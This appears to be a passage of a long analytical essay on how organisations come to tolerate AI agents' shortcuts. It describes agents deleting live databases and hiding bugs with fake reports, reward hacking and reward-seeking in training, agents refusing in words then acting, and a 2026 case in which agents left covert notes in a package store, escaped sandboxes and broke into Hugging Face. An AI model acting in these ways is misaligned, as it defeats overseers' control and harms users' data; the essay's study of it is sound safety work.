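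An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

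The testers worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own company's database. The low stakes are a less convincing explanation for the fall within a session, because the testers had equally little to lose at the beginning and the end. The fall looks like fatigue or habit in individuals, which is not yet normalisation in Vaughan's sense.

If people are anywhere near as inattentive in ordinary work, approval prompts had lost most of their protective effect before anyone turned them off, because people kept approving commands but stopped reading them. Turning off a prompt that stops 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands lets only about 16 per cent more of them through. A manager who checked the records before the prompts were turned off would have found a human approval for every command.

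Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and would have allowed only six that testers stopped. A team that replaces prompts with auto mode may therefore be safer, even though it gives up a human check.

However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and commands chosen by people, like the planted errors in the shop's example, may not resemble an agent's own mistakes. In an earlier test, a previous version of auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that Anthropic employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as permission, such as the user's approval of a similar action. Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approved every action carefully. It still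 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Less supervision, or better-aimed supervision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

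Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are directing their attention better, and requiring them to approve every action would slow them down without necessarily making them safer. The experiment with paid testers supports this to some extent, because the approvals that experienced users give up may not have been very useful.

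The interruptions are limited evidence of careful supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow isn't guarding against a dangerous action. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. And because the figures are averages for each level of experience, the people who interrupt most could be the ones who still approve actions by hand.

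The rise from 20 to 40 per cent between new and experienced users could also partly reflect which people became heavy users, rather than changes in each user's behaviour. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the study in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

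The agent's longest turns grew longer, which is some evidence of growing trust. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then later fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so better models probably don't explain all of it. But the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and Anthropic thinks its models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

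Interruption can safely replace approval only for actions that are slow or easy to undo. A developer who is watching an agent build a gift-card page can stop it when the layout goes wrong and lose a few minutes. If the agent deletes the customer table, the developer will probably notice only afterwards.

Anthropic used a model to classify actions by its business customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At the busier shop's 100,000 actions a month, that would still be 800. The shop could keep approval prompts for those 800 and drop the rest, which would make its developers more likely to read what they approve.

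### Trust before any visible harm

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to this loosening of checks in his essay "The Normalization of Deviance in AI". His main argument, quoted in a blog post of the same title by Willison (2025), is that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models do not consistently follow instructions. This usually goes well, so they lower their guard or stop human oversight altogether. Rehberger says they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

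Rehberger and Willison worry most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. At the online shop, for example, a product review might contain an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before an attack caused serious economic harm.

In his review of the year, Willison admitted that he too ran agents without confirmations all the time, although he knew the risks. It had not hurt him yet, he wrote, "and that's the problem". In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) then predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. The worst version would be a worm that spread by adding itself to shared software packages. He also conceded that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack,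 and that none had happened.

Rehberger's claim covers more than the acceptance of a particular workaround. When the shop leaves its payment test disabled, it departs from a rule, and somebody can point to the line of code. A team that lets an agent both read customers' emails and issue refunds may have broken no rule and seen nothing unusual, but it has come to trust the agent's output more than it should. NASA's engineers had damaged rings to measure, while a company that nobody has attacked may have no similar evidence of danger. Rehberger's argument is therefore closer to Starbuck and Milliken's account of managers who trim a precaution after each success.

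A clean record is also less informative than the rule of three implies, because attackers choose when to attack and may ignore an agent until it has access to something worth stealing. If an agent gains that access after a year without an attack, that year is poor evidence about the next one.

This argument can survive any outcome, because a year without an attack can be read as complacency and an attack as the predicted disaster. Willison's failed predictions should be treated as evidence, if only that such attacks were harder or less rewarding than he had thought. Rehberger's case would be stronger with evidence that companies had loosened their checks because earlier results were good. Anthropic's usage data fit that explanation, but they could also mean that users simply wanted fewer interruptions.

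By August 2026 Willison had partly changed his mind. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), he accepted that automatic review was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He was responding partly to a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode. He still wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any reviewer could catch a software package whose instructions told the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing.

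That month *Fragments*, a software developer's blog (Fowler, 2026), applied Rehberger's term to AI companies whose models had escaped from their test environments. Those incidents concerned how companies contained their own models, a different problem from trusting text that an attacker may have written.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which sells browser-based programming tools. The agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change the live system.

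Lemkin had some warning. The day before he discovered the deletion, he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and false reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). He had also seen it overwrite code and make changes he had not asked for. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* describes him as still positive at the end of that day because he liked the agent's writing and how it responded to ideas.

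He had therefore carried on after earlier deviations, but they do not seem to have become normal to him. He objected to them publicly and said he had repeated one instruction eleven times in capital letters. He also had very little time to form a habit.

The more serious weakness was in the design, which let the agent reach the live database while it was still building the application and did not enforce the freeze. After the deletion, Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. It also started work on a mode in which users could plan without putting their code at risk.

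The deletion looks more like a single failure than the end of a long drift on Lemkin's part. It might reflect drift on Replit's part if the company had seen similar deletions in other customers' projects and left the design unchanged, but the published accounts do not establish whether it had. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is text a model generated when Lemkin asked for a reason, not a record of what caused the deletion.

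Lemkin's behaviour afterwards comes closer to tolerance. The agent had told him that he could not restore the database, but the restore worked. He resumed work on 19 July, and the next day the agent broke another freeze. He kept going until he found that Replit could not guarantee that a test would run without deleting a database. Unlike Dillon and Tinsley's participants, who judged near misses much like successes, Lemkin took his near miss as a warning and concluded within days that the service was not ready.

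### Amazon's missing second approval

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, is a more likely case of drift. The company's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted and recreated a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour disruption. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers would normally need a second person's approval for such a change, but this engineer did not.

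Amazon blamed the engineer's "broader permissions than expected" and called it a coincidence that an AI tool was involved. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default. After the outage, it began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

If Amazon is right, somebody set one engineer's permissions wrongly and nobody noticed, so the company was not tolerating a known problem. Drift is more plausible on its employees' account. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says employees reported at least two recent disruptions involving AI tools, which a senior employee called "small but entirely foreseeable". If the other disruption happened before the 13-hour outage, and managers knew its cause but left the permissions unchanged, they had accepted the risk.

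Amazon also disputes the second incident. In its published reply, which the software company Docker quotes on its blog, Amazon called the claim "entirely false". But in the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon objected only that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service.

The employees' version also resembles what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution. AWS introduced a new kind of operator in July 2025 but did not make sure the second approval applied to it. That could happen without anyone growing used to a risk. To show normalisation, an investigator would need to know when managers learned the approval was missing and how many changes they then allowed without it.

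### A drift pathway at Google DeepMind

In both incidents, an agent that a team was already using caused harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a slower danger, in which staff rely so heavily on one model that they weaken the defences against the next model.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do this, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the necessary abilities. Six outside reviewers looked for routes to severe harm that the safety case had missed.

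The reviewers called one group of routes "precursor pathways", in which a model now in use weakens the company's safety arrangements and a later model exploits the weakness. The first model might do this deliberately, but the reviewers also included organisational drift through over-reliance on AI. For example, if a model did good work for months, staff might give it more autonomy and check it less. As they did less of the work themselves, they would also understand less of what they were meant to check. This could happen without the first model causing any harm or anyone noticing a workaround.

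The move to a later model adds a useful consideration to the older theories. NASA grew used to damage in much the same joint from one flight to the next, whereas a software team can relax its checks because of one model's record and then apply the relaxed checks to another model. Allow rules make this easy because they can specify a command without specifying a model. A rule that lets an agent run Python can therefore stay in force after the supplier replaces the model the team had come to trust.

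This pathway rests on expert judgement. The reviewers brainstormed possible pathways as a group, then worked out four in more detail. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They did not know which of its teams would use the model or what oversight would apply, so they could not observe whether the company was drifting.

The reviewers did cite real accidents elsewhere. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers used this case to show that an ordinary change can do severe harm without any stealth, but it is not evidence that reliance on AI weakens oversight.

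Some of Anthropic's figures match the beginning of the pathway. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Well-earned trust would produce the same figures, so to distinguish it from drift, Anthropic would also need to test whether its staff still understood the work they accepted.

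## 2025 to 2026: Experiments on how an agent's shortcut becomes a habit

An agent's shortcut can become a habit only if something carries it from one step or task to the next. There are five likely carriers.

| Carrier | What it stores | Who can see it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of a long run | Earlier steps, tool results and replies | Anyone who opens the log | Starting a new run |
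| Saved memory and skill files | Notes on past tasks, reusable scripts | Anyone with access who knows where to look | Deleting the note or script |
| Instruction files | Standing rules for the agent | Everyone who works on the project | Editing the file |
| Messages between agents | Requests, reports and advice | Anyone who can read both agents' logs | Deleting the message and every copy of it |
| Training | Changes to the model itself | Nobody directly, only through tests | Retraining or changing the model |

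Researchers have measured some of these carriers by running real models, usually in a sandbox or a mock company. They have studied others only through simulations, whose results depend on what the author built in, or through mathematical arguments, which hold only where their assumptions do.

### The context of a long run

An agent's earlier steps stay in the model's input, so one unusual step may lead to another. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) measured something close to this in about 7,000 recorded runs, in which 22 models each tried 108 tasks three times. For each task, Lee counted a tool as off the usual route if it appeared in half or fewer of the successful runs. After one off-route call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-route too, more than double the normal rate. When the same model succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another, the successful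 runs stayed slightly closer to the usual route. This difference was undetectable halfway through the runs and became clear only near the end.

Lee argues that small departures from the usual route build on each other and cause failures, but a departure does not necessarily break a rule. An agent that disables the shop's payment test may use the same editing tool as one that repairs it, and Lee's measure would not distinguish the two. Repeated departures may also be innocent, since an unusual obstacle may require several unusual tools in a row.

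Restarting a run clears its context. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Trimming the context mid-run is riskier. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs of nine models, most of them old or small. As tasks made up of many simple operations grew longer, agents that kept only a shortened history got worse faster than agents that kept everything, probably because the shortened history left out things they needed.

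Mittal also had agents follow a hidden chain from one link to the next. Seven of the nine models always managed two links, but none managed 16 in more than a third of its attempts. These failures were errors rather than workarounds, but they are relevant because a team that trims an agent's context to remove a bad habit may also make the agent worse at its job.

### Steps that add up to a violation

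Risk can also build up in the context even when the agent repeats no shortcut. Suppose the shop asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and email it to the team. The agent takes steps that each look reasonable by themselves: it reads the customer records, saves some to a working file, and sends a summary that still contains private details.

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated workplace. After each step, they assigned the run one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo its actions.

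They then fitted a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. If P is the table of these chances, P^h gives the chance of reaching a violation within h steps. From the second level, "mild", the chance of a violation at the next step was 13 per cent. If a run stayed at "mild" until a violation occurred, its chance of a violation within five steps would be 1 − 0.87^5, or about 50 per cent. The fitted model gives 46 per cent because runs can also move to levels from which a violation at the next step is less likely.

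The paper's most alarming claim, that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety, follows from the design of its model. A violation is the only level that a run can never leave, and every other level has some chance of leading to one, so an endless run would be certain to reach it. But real tasks end, and these runs lasted at most 25 steps. Of the 357 runs, 171 finished without a violation.

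Violation rates varied widely by type of task. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 on data handling, but only four of 90 on system administration and two of 67 on debugging did. The figure for communication is probably too high, because the labels depended on which tool the agent used and not on what it wrote. An email with the private details removed could still count as a leak.

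Dhodapkar and Pishori also built a monitor that caught 36 of 38 violating runs, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised false alarms on four of the 34 other runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 20 of the violating runs. But the monitor had an advantage because it assessed risk by much the same rules that had produced the labels.

The paper calls this build-up "safety drift", but it differs from Snook's practical drift because nobody's practice changes from one day to the next. The risk rises within a run because the agent has already read the data, and the next run starts at "safe" again.

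### Pressure to meet a target

A target can push an agent away from its instructions. Dhodapkar and Pishori cite a benchmark, ODCV-Bench, in which agents routinely broke ethical constraints while pursuing performance goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied the effect of pressure over a long run by having four models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. In one version, the agent's instructions were to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news about more profitable competitors and emails from stakeholders who wanted higher profits, though nobody told it to change its goal.

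The researchers compared the share of its budget that each agent put into suitable companies with and without the pressure. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). When agents with ordinary instructions were told to maximise profit and pressured to cut emissions, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Results varied widely between models and between versions of the instructions. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) in the hardest setting.

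In another version, the agents first had to pursue a different goal temporarily, such as profit, and then return to the original one. They drifted more after a longer temporary phase. The researchers found evidence that agents became more prone to copying patterns in their context as it grew. This is the closest of these results to a habit within a single run.

Once an agent had bought shares that went against its goal, it began to receive news articles praising the fund's strategy. This praise resembles the successful launches at NASA, each of which made the last O-ring damage look acceptable. The agents faced other pressures at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much difference the praise made. A simple follow-up would be to give the praise to only one of two groups of agents.

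### Refusing and then acting

A person who checks an agent's work may read what it wrote without looking at what it did. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested how far the two can differ by asking seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in writing, but four of them (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) then used their tools. In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, and then tried to run code to remove the record.

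This was a pilot study with four tasks, and each model attempted the deletion only once in the main test. The researchers also counted any tool use as a failure, so an agent that only opened the file scored the same as one that tried to delete the record. Newer models may do better.

The program around the model probably contributed too, because it kept prompting the model for its next step after a refusal, up to a limit of ten turns. A company could prevent this by making the program stop at a refusal. Otherwise, a manager who reads only the refusal will believe that the agent followed the rules. This is a small case of structural secrecy, although the log contains every action.

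### Saved memory and reusable tools

An agent's saved notes remain when a new run clears its context. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes in agents that improve themselves through experience. They tested agents that saved memories, reused their own tools, changed their workflow, or retrained their own model.

In one experiment, a customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds and kept a memory of how each exchange went. The researchers tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable at first. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. It appeared from the logs that the agent had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

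This experiment is closer to Vaughan's account than the others, because a departure led to a good result, which then served as a precedent. However, it was only one series of rounds with one model. The precedent was also a piece of text that a real company could find and delete, unlike NASA engineers' memories of successful launches.

A broader test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave them to seven models along with a new request. On average, the models took the harmful shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases, and never did so without the memories. One medical agent told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. Telling the models to treat the memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4 per cent. These figures show how strongly a bad precedent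 can influence an agent, but not how often agents acquire one, because the researchers wrote the memories themselves.

Notes that seem useful can also do harm. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and summarised the strategies it had used. With those notes in its input, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4 per cent to 54.4 per cent. A developer reading the notes might well see nothing wrong with them.

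Agents can also save scripts and written methods, sometimes called skills, for later tasks. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. The agent could reuse that tool in the second task, which involved a security risk. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases.

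Only about half of that figure involves a flaw the agent had saved. In 34.5 per cent of cases the saved tool was unsafe, while in the other 31 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. To find out whether reuse makes agents less safe, the researchers would also need to know how often agents fail the second task when they write a new tool for it.

Problems in a workflow can be even harder to recognise. The researchers let a program improve an agent's workflow for programming tasks over 20 rounds. The winning version produced three answers and combined them into one, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the request was for harmful code, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Combining answers sounds harmless, so a reviewer would have had to test the new workflow on harmful requests to discover this.

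### Instruction files that people edit

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions that developers keep with the project's code. Suppose a developer at the online shop is tired of the agent getting stuck and adds the line "If the payment test fails twice, skip it." The agent will read that line at the beginning of every later run, whichever developer starts it, even after the shop switches to a new model.

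Shao and colleagues did not test this route, because they studied changes that agents make to themselves. An experiment that merely added such a line would mostly show that agents follow instructions. Drift depends on whether people leave the line in place after the reason for it has gone.

An instruction file gives an investigator better evidence that the shop accepted the shortcut than the other carriers do. If the shop keeps the file under version control, the history shows who added the line and when, and perhaps who approved it. The agent's saved notes, by contrast, may never have been read by a human.

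With this line in the file, the agent follows its written instructions when it skips the test, so a manager who compares its behaviour with those instructions will find no gap. Alaska Airlines had a similar problem, because its mechanics could follow the greasing schedule while the schedule became less safe. To see the change, the manager would need to compare the file with an older version, or with the shop's separate rule that every test must pass. If the agent can edit the file, the manager should also check whether a person wrote the line.

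### Messages between agents

One agent can pass a workaround to another as advice. In the earlier rollback example, the access agent might have deleted the emergency key because of a note from the deployment agent. Removing the note would not get rid of the workaround if the access agent had already copied it into its own memory.

The evidence here is thinner. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue mathematically that a group of agents cannot keep improving itself, stay isolated from people, and remain as safe as it was at the start. In their model, the agents produce text, retrain on it, and repeat the process without any new information from outside. If π* stands for human standards of safety and Θ_t for the state of the agents after round t, the information that the agents hold about those standards obeys

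I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t).

This is because, as with a photocopy of a photocopy, each copy can lose details of the original but cannot recover those already lost.

The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so by itself it shows only that the agents cannot gain information about safety, not that they must lose it. Wang and colleagues argue that they do lose it, because a limited sample of text will miss some situations and retraining then does nothing to preserve safe behaviour in them. That is plausible, but the argument concerns agents that retrain on each other's text. The shop's agents only read each other's messages, and they keep receiving tasks, test results and objections from people. The paper also describes agents reinforcing each other's false beliefs on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

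*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives much more precise figures, but they come from 847 simulated workflows in which several agents worked together, not from observing deployed agents. The simulated agents showed detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions, and those that drifted badly completed 50.6 per cent of their tasks, compared with 87.3 per cent for stable ones. These figures are projections from the simulation's assumptions, so a company cannot use them to predict how soon its own agents will drift.

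Some of the results are also partly circular. Rath uses an index of 12 measures to identify drift, one of which is how often people have to intervene, and then reports that drifting agents need about three times as many interventions. The measures may still help a team decide what to record, since they include changes in which tools an agent chooses and how often agents disagree.

### Training that rewards the result

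Training can spread a shortcut much further than a note can, because it changes the model that every customer uses. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If attempts that skip a flaky test score better, the model will skip such tests more often.

A shortcut spreads faster if it is already common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the effect of one batch of training as

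Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show a behaviour, Ā is the average scoring advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. The result, Δθ, is the gain in the behaviour's weight on a logarithmic scale. Suppose two shortcuts have the same scoring advantage, but one appears in 20 attempts out of 100 and the other in only one. The first will get 20 times as large a push from the batch. A shortcut that never appears will get none.

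*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models on nine million puzzle games and then rewarded them for successful outcomes. The models became more willing to switch to another approach where switching helped, and less willing where it did not. A puzzle is much simpler than a software project, but the result suggests that training need not make an agent cling to a shortcut regardless of results, as a person with a stubborn habit might. The agent takes the shortcut because it scored well, so changing the scores during training should change the behaviour.

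Training can spread traits that the grader does not reward directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Under the simplest form of the equation, a trait's average level rises when individuals with more of it tend to have more offspring. In training, high-scoring attempts play the role of individuals with many offspring. The researchers' estimates closely matched the changes they measured in trained models. Suppose agents that skip tests also happen to write short summaries. If skipping tests scores well, short summaries will spread too, and developers will be less likely to notice the skipped tests.

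A more general danger is that a model learns to work out what the grader will reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model might consider hard-coding the answers to a test, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. This model has not hacked the reward, but it avoided cheating because it expected to be caught, and that reason disappears when nobody is checking.

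In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe a grader prefers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. If a model ignored the grader's preferences, reversing them should not affect its choice.

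An earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The tendency to do what the grader rewarded also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. Many of these tests concerned harmless style choices.

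These models were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect is also not universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may depend on the model's size, the amount of training or the training tasks.

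Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments like the one in *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a company has enough computing for 1,000 batches. A trick that works in only one kind of task gets 100 batches of practice if the company divides them between ten kinds, but only ten batches if it divides them between 100. Working out what the grader rewards could succeed in all 1,000 batches either way.

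If this is right, varied training could reduce particular shortcuts, such as skipping tests, while strengthening a general tendency that leads to new ones. Reward-seeking would also be hard to train away. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so training doesn't favour either. Penalising a shortcut might only teach the model that graders check for that shortcut.

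Further safety training does not always undo the damage from other kinds of training either. In models that had trained on problems they set themselves, Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually, without the sudden jump they had observed in the refund experiment. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. An organisation that rents its model can test for a bad habit, add barriers or change supplier, but only the supplier can retrain the model.

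### How to test whether people accept the shortcuts

Almost all these experiments tested an agent by itself, with no manager or team to respond to what it did. Even the user who gave the refund a high rating was simulated. The experiments show that shortcuts can arise and that some carriers make them last, but can't show whether an organisation comes to accept them. Anthropic's study of approval prompts involved people, but its testers worked through individual sessions and had no shared standard that could change over time.

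An experiment on acceptance would need real teams and several weeks. Suppose researchers hired 80 teams of three developers to maintain copies of the online shop with the help of a coding agent. Each team would first write its own rules and judge whether each of a dozen described workarounds was acceptable. The researchers would control the agent so that, for 40 teams chosen at random, one change in ten contained a workaround that caused no visible harm during the study. The other 40 teams would get the same work without any workarounds.

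The agent should mention every workaround in its summary, and the researchers should later ask the developers which changes had contained one, to distinguish teams that accepted a workaround from teams that never noticed it. At the end, each team would judge the original dozen workarounds again. If Vaughan's account applies, the teams that had watched workarounds succeed should have become more tolerant than the others, even of workarounds that broke their own written rules. If they had only grown tired of reading summaries, they would miss more workarounds but judge the original dozen as strictly as before.

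A team could sensibly become more tolerant if it had learned that a check was useless. The researchers should therefore include checks they know catch serious faults, even if no such fault occurs during the study.

The researchers could also replace one developer in some of the teams after three weeks. A newcomer who had never seen a workaround succeed might object to the first one the agent proposed. If the older members explained that this was how the team did things, and the newcomer approved the next workaround, the researchers would have seen the team pass on its acceptance. In other teams, they could announce that a new model had replaced the agent. If the developers kept approving workarounds without any record to judge the new model by, they would be giving it the tolerance they had learned with the old one.

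## May to July 2026: The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. No person had told them to. Since May, agents at OpenAI had been leaving notes for each other and reaching the internet from environments the company had meant to seal off, and some staff had noticed. Unlike the experiments on agents' shortcuts, this case involves managers, although OpenAI has published little about what they were thinking.

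### From a missing file to a break-in

Most of the public evidence comes from a technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August. The agents worked in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access, but they could fetch approved software packages from a store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Many agents shared one login to this store, so a file that one agent left there could reach the others.

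On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive documents that it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store, failed, and left a stray file behind. On 12 May another agent could not get a protein database file it needed and deliberately left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the store also served as a message board.

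| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried to reach the internet during an impossible task and left a stray file in the store | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in the store | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Late May | Reached the internet through the store, partly with information from the notes | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing reported |
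| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the store during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Responders found signs of administrator-level control | Took the store offline and revoked the agents' logins |
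| 5–7 July | Nothing reported | Leaders of the response did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered | Blocked the known routes, rebuilt the store, and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security tool raised an alert | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |

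Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. It linked the break-in to its agents only on 20 July, when its investigators found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored outside the company. An alert about OpenAI's own systems had led the investigators to those files.

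This table has the hindsight problem that critics found in Dekker's account of flight 261. It lists the signals that turned out to matter and omits every other alert the responders handled in those weeks. The starting date is also partly a choice, because an agent had already written a file to the store on 20 April.

### Rewarded shortcuts and unsolvable tasks

After the break-in, OpenAI searched millions of recorded runs for the origins of the agents' behaviour and found that training had rewarded some of it. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program by trying inputs on a hidden original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and earned a reward. Another agent had to get a particular time to appear on a post on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and also earned a reward. The graders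 evidently checked the outcome and did not penalise the method.

This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal research model that later led the break-in. It was especially common when an agent's expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious ones, such as those passing data to another agent, rose sharply. Both increases would be expected if training was reinforcing the behaviour. But OpenAI does not report repeating the training without the faulty tasks, so other changes during the run may have contributed.

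ExploitGym then gave the agents many more tasks that they could not finish. Each task asks an agent to attack a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents had concluded that some tasks might be impossible, which appears to have motivated the cheating.

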